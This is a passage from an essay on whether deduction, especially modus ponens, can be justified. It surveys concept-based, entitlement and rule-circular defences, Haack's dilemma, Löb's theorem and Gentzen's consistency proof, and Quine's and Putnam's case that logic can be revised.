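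Boghossian's solution is that a good concept doesn't require people to accept a theory outright when they could have accepted something more cautious. To understand "neutrino", for example, a physicist needs to accept only that *if* anything fits neutrino theory, neutrinos do, so she can still ask whether neutrinos exist. We can't treat "if" with the same caution, because the cautious version, "if there is something that 'if' stands for, then ...", already uses "if". So thinkers are not at fault for accepting modus ponens outright, since they had no more cautious option.

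Williamson objects that people can understand a word while rejecting the inferences that supposedly come with it. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes on his arguments, describes two invented philosophers who deny that every vixen is a vixen. Peter thinks that "every F is G" implies that there are Fs, and he believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Stephen's theory of vagueness commits him to saying that the sentence is neither true nor false. Both are fluent speakers with odd opinions, and it would be strange to say that they don't understand English.

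Williamson also has a real example. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published a case against modus ponens itself. Just before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who had read the polls had good reason to believe that

- if a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson;
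- a Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads from these to "if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson". But the reader of the polls had no reason to believe that, since Carter was far ahead of Anderson. Most logicians still think modus ponens is valid, and Williamson is content to assume so. His point is that McGee obviously understands "if" and yet rejects some instances of modus ponens.

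Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, distinguishes two ways an expert can stop accepting a rule. His example is a logician, Vanna, who rejects the inference from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" because she thinks the rule behind it fails in quantum mechanics. She may still feel inclined to accept the inference when she considers it by itself, and Boghossian thinks understanding "and" requires this inclination. If instead she says she can't imagine why anyone was ever tempted by the inference, it is no longer clear that she means by "and" what other people mean.

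This is a reasonable defence of the link between understanding and inference, but it makes the link less useful. Many fallacies also seem compelling when considered in isolation. If understanding "if" requires only that modus ponens seem compelling, people need a further reason to trust that impression. Schechter and Enoch argue in *Meaning and Justification* that facts about meaning can't be the fundamental justification of modus ponens. Boghossian himself acknowledges in *What is inference?* (2012) that a correct account of inference threatens to undermine his concept-based story.

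### Methods that people can't do without

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter start from what people need to do. In a parable they borrow from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, a blind man lost in the mountains finds a trail with his stick. He doesn't know whether it leads to safety or over a precipice, but he is right to follow it, because if anything will get him out, the trail will.

Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, propose that some projects are not optional for a rational person, such as explaining the world around us, deciding what to do, and planning for the future. A thinker is entitled to use a method as basic, without deriving it from another method, if such a project meets two conditions:

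- She can succeed in the project by using the method.
- She can't succeed in it if the method is ineffective.

Their example for modus ponens is planning for contingencies. Someone who plans to take the ferry if the bridge is closed, and then learns that the bridge is closed, has to draw the conclusion or the plan was pointless. Someone who could never draw such conclusions couldn't carry out conditional plans. Planning doesn't require affirming the consequent, so that inference gets no similar support.

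One might object that this shows only that modus ponens is useful. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that the Earth is flat, you have a practical reason to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. Enoch and Schechter reply that their account requires more than usefulness. The project must be one that a rational person can't abandon, the method must be indispensable to it, and the person must use the method as basic, which excludes anyone who adopts it because of a bribe. They also say that their account is a theorist's explanation of why people are entitled to the rule. People need only follow the rule, not know the explanation, so there is no further premise for the Tortoise to ask them to write down.

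The account still has awkward consequences. Suppose a jealous god, unknown to you, gives true explanations to people who practise mystical contemplation and sabotages everyone who looks for the best explanation of the evidence. If contemplation is your basic method, the account may imply that you are entitled to it. Enoch and Schechter say this depends on the details, and that they would accept the result if they had to. Mikayla Kelley has since developed a version that relies less on practical needs, because it counts only projects indispensable to inquiry.

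Another objection is stronger against inductive methods than against modus ponens. Reichenbach argued that if any method of prediction works, induction does, but critics showed that his argument supports infinitely many rival inductive rules equally well. Someone could likewise judge which explanation is "best" by a slightly different standard and perhaps explain the world just as successfully. It is harder to think of a rival to modus ponens that would serve a planner as well. For example, a person whose rule was to use modus ponens every day except Thursday would fail to carry out their plans for Thursday.

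Experience has a place in this account, because whether creatures like us can make plans by using modus ponens is partly a question of fact, and a philosopher who says that we can has learned it by watching people. But the planner's entitlement to use the rule depends on the fact itself, not on her having the philosopher's evidence for it. This theory seems more promising than the other because it explains why a rule deserves trust and not only why it seems compelling. Elsewhere, Boghossian also appeals to arguments for modus ponens that use modus ponens, but he agrees that these can't be what first entitles anyone to the rule.

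### Background assumptions

People also take for granted that the past was real and that nature is regular. These are beliefs about the world, not rules for getting from one belief to another. Carroll's regress therefore doesn't show that they can't be premises, and they need a separate defence.

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed such beliefs in *On Certainty*, a set of notes from the end of his life. Historians check stories about Napoleon, but not whether every report about him rests on forgery or illusion. A person doing a calculation trusts that the figures on the paper aren't changing by themselves. Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." In his view, testing anything involves leaving something else untested, even for someone with unlimited time.

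Not all hinges are permanent. One of Wittgenstein's was that he had never been on the moon. As Wright explains, doubting this in 1950 would have meant wondering how he could have forgotten the journey and how everybody had kept the technology secret. Twelve people have since walked on the moon. Wittgenstein allowed for such changes. In *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, Wright (2004) discusses a passage where Wittgenstein imagined some propositions hardening into a channel through which the others flow. Scholars disagree about how much theory to read into these metaphors. In *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, Penelope Maddy denies that he held the theory of knowledge that philosophers have since built on them.

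Wright gives the most detailed one in "Warrant for Nothing", his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). He begins with a sceptical argument that generalises Hume's. Suppose I seem to remember that it rained yesterday, and conclude that it did. My apparent memory is evidence for rain only if the world existed yesterday and didn't begin this morning, complete with false memories. But it seems I can show that the world existed yesterday only by inferring it from particular things that happened then, such as the rain. The same circle arises for other people's minds, which we know about from their behaviour, and for the material world, which we know about from our senses.

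Wright accepts that we can't get evidence for these very general beliefs, but he denies that we therefore have no right to them. He thinks there may be a kind of warrant, which he calls entitlement, that is a right to trust something without evidence. He compares it to a legal or moral right, which people can have and act on without knowing they have it.

For one kind of entitlement, he gives the example of counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. The result is no good unless his eyes and memory were working and no books were popping in and out of existence. He could have his eyes tested, but then he would be trusting them to read the optician's report. In his view we may trust a presupposition of an inquiry if two conditions hold:

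- We have no sufficient reason to think it false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

Wright says "trust" because merely acting on an assumption isn't enough to justify confidence in the result. If we have no idea whether a tape measure is accurate, we can still use it when we have nothing better, but it would be irrational to be confident that a table we measure with it is 1.75 metres long.

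One worry is that this licenses wishful thinking. Sextus had already complained that if one person may assume something without proof, another may assume the opposite. Wright considers a gambler who predicts tomorrow's winners at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. The gambler's project presupposes that the dice have some predictive power, so why isn't he entitled to trust them? Wright answers that we could easily discredit the method by collecting the race results, and that looking at race results is more secure than rolling dice. The gambler's assumption therefore fails the first and second conditions.

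This answers the gambler well, but only if there is a more secure way to check. Wright, who describes the whole project as damage limitation, admits that assumptions about what the world contains raise a further problem. Our belief in a material world also fails his second condition, because we have no idea how to check that belief at all, rather than finding that each check leads to another. He tentatively suggests that any rational being may need some view about what exists beyond its immediate awareness. But he concedes that if this is the best defence available, it is unclear why someone else couldn't fill the gap with wood spirits or gods.

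Wright is more hopeful about the regularity of nature. People have to make decisions, and to do so they need some idea of what would happen if they chose each option. That is possible only if nature has regularities, so they may trust that it does unless they have evidence to the contrary. Wright thinks a similar argument supports trusting that the past is real, since past events supply the evidence about regularities. This resembles Enoch and Schechter's defence of modus ponens, and both seem to answer Sextus in part. They explain why we can't just swap our starting point for the opposite one, but they don't give evidence that our starting point is true.

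### Describing a world where the assumption is false

The two defences look alike, but they face different challenges. A sceptic about the past can describe her scenario exactly. In Bertrand Russell's version, the world sprang into being five minutes ago with people who "remember" an unreal past. Fossils and archives would be just as we find them, so no historian could find evidence against it. We can describe a breakdown of nature just as easily. Everything happens as it really did until midnight, and then, unpredictably, bread starts to poison people and stones fall upwards. Each story is consistent with everything observed so far, so it makes sense to ask what entitles us to think it false.

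It is much harder to tell such a story about modus ponens, just as it was hard to describe a Thursday on which the Socrates syllogism stops working. The sceptic would also have to work out what else would be true in a world where modus ponens fails, and people use "if" and modus ponens to reason from a supposition to its consequences in just this way.

McGee's example doesn't describe such a world, because the election happened in ours. If he is right, modus ponens was never valid for an "if" with another "if" inside it, and logicians had stated the rule too broadly. Logicians have also built formal systems in which modus ponens fails for some symbol that resembles "if", but they ordinarily rely on modus ponens to prove things about those systems. These are good reasons to think that people can be wrong about which rules are correct, but they don't describe a possible future in which a correct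 rule fails.

The regress of justification is therefore a more serious problem for background assumptions than for logic. A sceptic can object to both on the grounds that every chain of reasons comes to an end. But she can also offer a specific alternative to the belief that the past is real or that nature is regular, one that fits all the evidence, and she has no such alternative to logic. Without one, it is hard to see what further observations of successful deductions could be evidence for.

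This difference undermines the inductivist's comparison between trusting modus ponens tomorrow and trusting bread tomorrow, but it doesn't make logic self-justifying. Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't have been false either, and people still needed a proof before they were entitled to rely on it. Nor does our inability to describe something guarantee that it is impossible, as Vinding insists.

Written deductions do rely on some background assumptions, as Wittgenstein's example of the figures on the paper shows. Induction can't supply all of them, since it depends on memory as much as a long proof does. Induction also depends on nature being regular, but the step from A and B to Z doesn't.

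## Whether logic can be justified without a vicious circle

People may be entitled to use modus ponens before anyone has argued for it, but logicians do argue for it, and textbooks contain proofs that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Susan Haack's 1976 paper asks whether such proofs justify anything. Haack was objecting to a habit among philosophers of induction, who took it for granted that deduction either needs no defence or can easily get one. She set a dilemma about deduction beside Hume's dilemma about induction:

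- **Hume's:** A deductive defence of induction would prove too much, namely that induction never goes wrong when its premises are true. An inductive defence would be circular.
- **Haack's:** An inductive defence of deduction would prove too little, namely that deduction usually preserves truth. A deductive defence would be circular.

If Haack is right, deduction is no easier to justify than induction. This alone does not help the inductivist, who needs induction to be well enough justified to support deduction.

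### Modus ponens and modus morons

Logicians define the simplest kind of "if" by a truth table, which gives the truth value of "if A then B" for each combination of A and B:

| A | B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A and "if A then B" are both true only in the first row, and B is true there too. Achille Varzi's review of Haack's collected papers, *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, spells this out as an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

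1. Suppose that A and "if A then B" are true.
2. By the truth table, if A and "if A then B" are true, then B is true.
3. So B is true. (**From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.**)

The last step uses the rule that the argument is meant to justify. Spelling out the smaller steps doesn't remove the circularity. *Semantics and the Justification of Deductive Inference* (Gullberg and Lindström, 2007) gives a seven-line version that uses modus ponens twice.

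None of the premises says that modus ponens is valid, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion in the crude way. It is rule-circular, which means that it uses the rule in one of its steps. Haack's complaint is that anyone can defend a bad rule in the same way. Her example is affirming the consequent (inferring A from "if A then B" and B), which she called modus morons. Someone who reasons like this will conclude from wet ground that it is raining, even with a sprinkler running in front of them. Their defence goes:

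1. Suppose that B and "if A then B" are true.
2. Then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
3. By the truth table, if A is true, then if B is true, "if A then B" is true.
4. So A is true. (**From 2 and 3, by modus morons.**)

Lines 2 and 3 are both correct. Line 3 has the form "if A is true, then line 2", so modus morons lets us infer line 4, "A is true", from lines 2 and 3. Objecting that line 4 doesn't follow amounts to saying that modus morons is invalid, which is the point in question. Gullberg and Lindström construct a similar defence of "tonk", the connective that lets people infer anything from anything.

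### Why the two rules are not on a par

A person who uses modus morons can find a counterexample to it in the same truth table that was used to defend it. In the third row, A is false and B is true, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

In *Deviant Rules*, Bloch, Pleitz and colleagues (2016) base a reply to Haack on this kind of trouble. They use natural deduction, a way of setting out proofs that the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published in 1934. Each logical word has a rule for introducing it and a rule for eliminating it. To introduce "if A then B", we assume A and derive B from it. Gentzen thought of the introduction rule as a sort of definition, and of the elimination rule as a consequence of that definition. On this view, "if A then B" means that we can derive B from A, so once we have A, we can infer B, which is modus ponens. Modus morons doesn't fit the introduction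 rule, because deriving B from A doesn't let us infer A from B. Philosophers describe this mismatch as a lack of "harmony" between the two rules.

There are also more drastic symptoms. No truth table can suit both rules, because the introduction rule makes "if A then B" true when A is false and B is true, and modus morons requires it to be false in that case. Together the rules also prove everything:

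1. Assume that the Moon is made of cheese.
2. Under this assumption, as under any other, it is either raining or not raining.
3. So if the Moon is made of cheese, it is either raining or not raining. (By the introduction rule.)
4. It is either raining or not raining.
5. So the Moon is made of cheese. (From 3 and 4, by modus morons.)

Haack accepted all this in her response, *The Grounds of Logic* (2016), and thanked Bloch and colleagues for their careful work. She added that she had never thought modus morons was a good rule, which was why it had that name.

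Modus morons would be in harmony with a different introduction rule, one that let people assert "if A then B" when they have derived A from B. But "if A then B" would then mean what we express by "if B then A", and modus morons would be modus ponens in a confusing notation. So a community that uses modus morons either keeps our introduction rule and can prove that the Moon is made of cheese, or adopts the new one and doesn't disagree with us.

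This is a good answer to the charge that modus ponens is no better justified than its rival. It won't persuade anyone who doubts deduction as a whole, because every part of the answer is deductive.

### Persuading a doubter and explaining a practice

In a 1973 paper, also on the justification of deduction, the British philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished two kinds of argument by their purpose. A *suasive* argument is meant to convince somebody of its conclusion, so it fails if it uses a rule that person doubts. An *explanatory* argument is for people who already accept the conclusion and want to know why it is true, so it can use the rule it is explaining. An optician can likewise use her own eyes to learn how eyes work, although her findings couldn't convince someone who distrusted eyesight. Dummett thought that induction needs a suasive argument and deduction only an explanatory one,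 so he didn't accept that justifying the two is the same problem.

Charles Sanders Peirce had taken a similar position in 1868. In *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* he expected readers to object that his argument assumed the principles he was arguing for, and he replied that he wasn't addressing absolute sceptics. He thought even people who didn't doubt those principles might like to know how they come to be true.

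According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), Dummett's deepest question was how deduction can be legitimate and also give us new knowledge. Mill started from a similar puzzle of how anyone could learn something from the syllogism about the Duke of Wellington.

Haack didn't think Dummett's distinction solved the problem. As Varzi reports, she argued that already believing in deduction isn't enough to justify it, since otherwise every universally shared belief would count as justified. So people still need persuading, and a circular explanation can't persuade them. She also thought that supporters of a non-classical logic could explain their rules just as well as classical logicians.

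The second point is the stronger one. Modus morons fails when its users try to explain it, so some practices don't pass the test of being explained from the inside. But several coherent logics do pass, so the test can't show which of them is correct. On the first point, Haack is right that agreement isn't justification. It doesn't follow that we need an argument that would convince someone who accepts no rules of inference, because no argument on any subject could convince such a person.

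### Huber's two arguments

Huber thinks both halves of Haack's dilemma are less threatening than they look. He treats a rule of reasoning as advice about how to reach some goal, so justifying the rule means arguing that following it reaches that goal. He uses induction to justify deduction for one goal, and deduction to justify induction for another.

His inductive principle is that if every F we have been able to check is G, we may infer that all Fs are Gs. Here the Fs are inferences that follow the rules of classical logic, and an inference is G if it has at least one false premise or a true conclusion. Every F that anyone has been able to check is G, so by the principle all of them are. The conclusion is that classical logic *always* preserves truth, so Haack was wrong to think that an inductive defence could establish only that it usually does.

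Huber claims only that induction justifies deduction for someone whose goal is to avoid going from truth to falsehood in the actual world. He admits that this doesn't show that classical inferences *must* preserve truth. To show that by induction, we would need to have observed that each inference we checked couldn't have gone wrong, and we can't establish that without relying on the logic we are trying to justify.

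He also argues that *only* the classical rules have passed every test. Whenever we have tested a rule that goes beyond them, he says, we have found a case with true premises and a false conclusion. For example, a sprinkler provides a counterexample to modus morons. An inductive defence therefore separates the good rule from the bad one, which the rule-circular defence couldn't do.

The other half of Huber's view is a proof about induction, in the tradition of Reichenbach. Take the hypothesis that all swans are white:

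- If there is no black swan anywhere, nobody will ever observe one, so someone who follows the principle will accept the hypothesis and never drop it.
- If there is a black swan, someone will eventually observe it, and from then on a follower of the principle will reject the hypothesis for good.

Either way, a follower of the principle ends up with the right view and keeps it. The proof assumes that every relevant fact eventually turns up, that the observations are correct, and that nobody forgets them. Huber also proves that no other principle accepts true generalisations sooner and that, among principles equally quick to accept them, none drops false ones sooner. This speed requires some recklessness, since someone who has never seen a swan must infer both that all swans are white and that all swans are not white.

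Huber denies that he is arguing in a circle, and illustrates this with two friends, Ingrid, who represents induction, and Desmond, who represents deduction. Ingrid tells us that Desmond's rules preserve truth here, and Desmond tells us that Ingrid will eventually settle on the right generalisations wherever she is. These are different claims, and neither friend uses the other's testimony as a premise. We would learn nothing if each told us only that everything the other says is true.

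This avoids the crude circle, but what Desmond says about Ingrid is not very reassuring. Even if she will eventually be right, she may be wrong today, and she can never tell us that she has finished changing her mind. Hume wanted to know about the next loaf of bread, and a guarantee of being right eventually doesn't settle that. Similarly, Huber's proof gives us no reason to think that Ingrid will keep her *current* opinion of classical logic.

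### Does applying the inductive principle already use logic?

It matters to the inductivist whether someone could follow Huber's inductive argument without already trusting deduction. In his formal version, a counterexample to "all Fs are Gs" is a case where "this is F and not G" *follows logically* from the information available, so logic is part of the definition of the evidence. This hardly matters with swans, because we can just see that one is black, but it matters more when the question is whether a long inference conforms to the rules of classical logic.

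Suppose we have somehow concluded by induction that all classical inferences have a false premise or a true conclusion. To apply this to a particular inference, we have to use deduction again: the inference is classical, so it has a false premise or a true conclusion; its premises are true; so its conclusion is true. We could instead just keep using the classical rules, as Carroll's regress suggests we must at some point, but then the inductive conclusion plays no part in what we do.

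A further difficulty is that modus ponens has a perfect record because nothing we could have observed would have counted as a failure. When A is true, the truth table makes "if A then B" true only if B is also true, so nobody can find out by observing A and B that both premises are true without also finding out that the conclusion is. We might have learned the conditional in some other way, for example from a notice saying that the ferry runs if the bridge is closed. But if the bridge is closed and there is no ferry, we decide that the notice was wrong. By contrast, we can observe failures of modus morons, which infers A from "if A then B" and B. For example, someone might infer from wet grass that it rained when the water came from a sprinkler.

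Testing can also let a bad rule through. Imagine a queue with these three features:

- Somebody in it is behind nobody.
- Everybody in it has somebody behind them.
- No two people have the same person behind them.

No finite queue can have this pattern, so a rule that let us assert of any relation that it lacks the pattern would pass every test on finite collections. But the rule is invalid, because the whole numbers have the pattern. Huber discusses a similar case and replies that the critic is applying a double standard. If the critic knows the relevant facts about numbers, the inductivist may use them too, and then the rule fails its test. The reply is fair, but the inductivist still has to learn those facts somehow, and nobody has inspected all the whole numbers.

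### Accepting the circle

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a way out of the circle. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) that we justify particular inferences by showing that they follow valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Goodman called this circle virtuous, and he thought that agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs.

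This process would eliminate modus morons, since nobody who sees the sprinkler will accept that it must be raining. Huber doubts that the process works even for ordinary logic. Most people refuse to infer "Athens is the capital of Greece or the Moon is made of cheese" from "Athens is the capital of Greece", but hardly anyone has tried to change the rule that permits it. Philosophers have instead explained the refusal away. Paul Grice, for example, held that stating the conclusion would be uninformative and irrelevant but not false. Goodman could reply that this is the sort of adjustment he had in mind, because people keep the rule and change their minds about what was wrong with the inference.

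Huber's other objection is harder to answer. If an inference is good because we are willing to accept it, there seems to be no real difference between accepting it as deduction and accepting it as induction. Yet a deduction is supposed to guarantee its conclusion when its premises are true, whereas an induction is only supposed to make its conclusion probable. If we infer from many white swans that all swans are white, a black swan shows that the inference is invalid as a deduction, but it may still have been a good induction.

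Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, defends a different sort of loop in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. When someone keeps asking him to justify his beliefs, he eventually answers that he expects the future to resemble the past because this rule has usually worked before. He can see why the rule would work if the universe is simple, and how evolution might have produced a brain that uses it. He knows this reasoning is circular. But he thinks refusing to examine an assumption is very different from examining it as hard as possible with a mind that relies on it, because nobody has any other mind to use.

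He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that has "everything on this sheet is true" and "the mass of a helium atom is 20 grams" written on it. If we could learn from such a sheet just by believing it, we could find out about helium without contact with helium. There is no plausible account of how the paper would come to be right, but there is one for a brain shaped by natural selection, because brains that were hopeless at prediction would have died out.

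The problem is that an opposite loop is just as consistent as Yudkowsky's. He imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. The same evidence can also support different predictions, depending on prior beliefs. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If we assumed that the maker of the urn had picked the proportion of red balls at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If we assumed that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7/11.

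Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't pick our minds at random, but we know about evolution by induction. In Dummett's terms, Yudkowsky's loop explains why induction is reliable, if it is, but can't persuade anyone who reasons the other way. In a follow-up, *My Kind of Reflection*, he says that induction may help answer "Does induction work?", but that "because it works" doesn't answer "*Why* does induction work?" He admits that he hasn't worked out exactly how a reflective loop differs from circular logic.

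Very little of this concerns deduction. Yudkowsky remarks that no argument could convince a rock, and that a listener who didn't already use modus ponens might also be impossible to convince. He seems to think that a mind must already be using deduction before it can examine itself, and that it doesn't learn deduction from its record.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

Mathematicians have worked out precisely how much a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers. This turns statements about what Peano arithmetic can prove into statements about numbers, and Peano arithmetic can prove some of them.

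Gödel used this coding to construct a sentence that in effect means "I am not provable". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. The logician Leon Henkin then asked about a sentence that means "I *am* provable". Martin Löb answered in 1955 by proving more generally that if a system of this kind proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.

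Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because the conditional means only that the system can be trusted about P, so one might expect a sensible system to prove it for every P. The proof begins by assuming that the system proves this conditional for some P, and uses Gödel's coding to construct a sentence L stating "if L is provable, then P".

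1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L says. "L is provable" is also provable, because the system can check any proof of L. By modus ponens, P is provable. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
2. We assumed that the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining this with step 1, it proves "if L is provable, then P".
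3. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L.
4. Since it has proved L, it can also prove "L is provable". With step 2, this gives P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A consistent system can't prove P, so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. That conditional amounts to the statement that the system is consistent, so a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives differently, starting from a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

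None of this makes the system untrustworthy. A proof of its own consistency would be little reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the truth-table defence of modus ponens either. But extending that defence to all of Peano arithmetic takes a general notion of truth for arithmetical sentences, which Peano arithmetic can't define, so the extended defence needs a stronger system. That system can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, and defending it in the same way would take a still stronger system, so the circle is replaced by a regress.

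Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent relies on an ordering principle. If we start at any whole number and keep moving to smaller ones, we have to stop after finitely many steps. The same holds for certain infinite numbers called ordinals. The first of them, ω, comes after all the whole numbers, so any step down from ω lands on a whole number, and only finitely many more steps are possible. After ω come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and much later ω², ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The first ordinal after all these towers is called ε₀.

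Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal. If there were one such proof, we could therefore go down through the ordinals for ever. The ordering principle says that this is impossible, so no such proof exists. (The principle usually goes by the name of transfinite induction, but like ordinary mathematical induction it is a deductive method.)

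Gentzen's methods were otherwise weaker than Peano arithmetic, so he wasn't simply assuming what he wanted to prove. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the ordering principle. It can show for each particular ordinal below ε₀ that every descent from it ends, but not for all of them at once. Someone who doubted that arithmetic is consistent could reasonably doubt the ordering principle as well.

### How much is left to take on trust?

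Yudkowsky drew on these results in a short 2013 post, *You Only Need Faith in Two Things*. He claimed that everything else worth believing follows from two assumptions. The first is that "induction works" has some initial probability that isn't absurdly small. The second is that a single large ordinal is well-ordered, meaning that every descent from it ends.

The first item is a weaker assumption than it seems. Suppose one hypothesis correctly predicts each of a series of yes-or-no observations, while its rival treats them as coin tosses. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, so thirty of them multiply the odds by about a billion. Someone who started out almost certain that nature has no regularities would soon change their mind, unless they gave regularities an initial probability too small for any realistic amount of evidence to overcome. The second item works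 because if every descent from a large ordinal ends, so does every descent from a smaller one. Trusting one sufficiently large ordinal therefore supports the consistency of many mathematical systems at once, as trusting ε₀ does for Peano arithmetic.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that "deduction works" would need stating too. He is right that the two items are useless without deduction. The doubling of the odds comes from Bayes's theorem, and getting from an ordinal to the consistency of arithmetic takes deduction. But adding "deduction works" to the list wouldn't fill the gap, because somebody would still have to draw conclusions from the three items, which is the problem Carroll's Tortoise raises. Yudkowsky's list makes sense as a list of beliefs from which people draw conclusions by deduction. On this view, "induction works" is a hypothesis that gains support from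 evidence through deductive steps, the reverse of the order the inductivist proposes.

Induction may have more to contribute to the second item. Yudkowsky suggested that people might become more confident in a strong mathematical system as it passes tests that an inconsistent system would probably fail. Unlike a failure of modus ponens, a failure here is easy to describe, because somebody would prove a contradiction in the system. In 1902, for example, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege that he had found a contradiction in the system on which Frege had based arithmetic.

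## The view that logic can be revised in the light of evidence

A contradiction in a mathematical system is a clear failure, but nobody has managed to describe what it would be like for modus ponens to fail a test. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought experience could still give people reason to change their logic, because he believed they never test a belief by itself.

### Quine's picture

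In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compared everything people believe, including mathematics and logic, to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near the edge, because someone who walks down the street and sees none will give it up, along with a few related beliefs. Logic is near the middle, by which Quine meant only that no particular experience bears on it more than on other beliefs, and that people would rather change almost anything else first.

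When a prediction fails, people have to revise some belief, but the failure doesn't determine which one. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers kept the theory and found an unknown planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet, found none, and eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. Quine held that people could revise logic too. He wrote that "no statement is immune to revision", and that in choosing what to revise, people try to disturb as little as possible and to keep the whole system simple. Some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine asked how this differed in principle from Einstein replacing Newton.

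Mill thought that people learn the laws of logic by generalising from cases, but Quine's justification of logic doesn't depend on cases in which a law has held. In his view, people are justified in believing in atoms because a theory with atoms predicts experience better and more simply than one without them, and they are justified in accepting logic for the same reason. This is abduction applied to the whole of science at once. One difficulty for Mill was that no observation could have counted as a failure of modus ponens. Quine's account avoids this difficulty because people could have reason to give up a rule that no observation contradicts, if the system it belongs to became too clumsy to keep.

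Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the “Adoption Problem” and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, separate two claims that Quine treated as one. The first is that logic gets whatever justification it has from the success of the theories that use it. The second is that experience could give people reason to revise any part of logic. The second could be true without the first, since a belief that needs no support from experience might still be refuted by it. An inductivist who says that deduction rests on experience needs the first claim, but most of the debate has been about the second.

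Boghossian and Wright find the first claim puzzling because people also use logic to work out what would happen if the laws of physics were different. A rule's success in theories about the actual world doesn't obviously justify confidence in it in those cases. Quine's followers can answer that a logic that varied with the laws of physics would be more complicated, and that nothing suggests logic does vary. But this answer relies on simplicity, since nobody has observed a world with different laws.

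### Putnam's argument from quantum mechanics

In his 1968 paper "Is Logic Empirical?", the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that physics had already provided a reason to revise logic. He wanted to give up one of the distributive laws, which leads from "P and (Q or R)" to "(P and Q) or (P and R)". By this law, if Ann is in Paris and is either asleep or awake, then she is either in Paris and asleep or in Paris and awake. A 1981 Scientific American article compares the law to the rule in arithmetic that 2 × (3 + 4) equals (2 × 3) + (2 × 4).

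Electrons have a property called spin. A physicist can measure it along any direction, such as *x* or *z*, and the result is always "up" or "down". But if an electron is certain to give "up" along *x*, a measurement along *z* is equally likely to give either result, and no electron is ever certain to give a particular result along both. Putnam's argument concerns an electron that is *x*-up:

- "*x*-up and (*z*-up or *z*-down)" is true.
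- "*x*-up and *z*-up" is false.
- "*x*-up and *z*-down" is false.

By the distributive law, one of the last two should be true.

The first statement is true because of how quantum logic interprets "and" and "or". Physicists represent the state of the spin by an arrow, and here we can draw the arrows on a sheet of paper, all starting from the same point. Arrows along the horizontal line are *z*-up, arrows along the vertical line are *z*-down, and arrows along a diagonal halfway between them are *x*-up. "And" stands for whatever two lines have in common, and "or" stands for the smallest line or plane that contains both.

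The smallest thing that contains both the horizontal and the vertical line is the whole sheet, so "*z*-up or *z*-down" is true of every arrow. The diagonal and the whole sheet have the diagonal in common, so the first statement is true of an *x*-up electron. But the diagonal meets the horizontal and vertical lines only at the starting point, which isn't an arrow, so neither "*x*-up and *z*-up" nor "*x*-up and *z*-down" is ever true. Drozdowska's *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic* works through a similar failure with position and momentum, citing the 1936 paper by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann that founded quantum logic.

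Putnam thought this change would remove the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. He could say, for instance, that the electron really was *z*-up or *z*-down before anyone measured it, without having to say that it was both *x*-up and *z*-up or both *x*-up and *z*-down. Bacciagaluppi recounts in *Is logic empirical?* (2013) that Putnam's claims were the main cause of a philosophical debate about quantum logic that lasted until the early 1980s.

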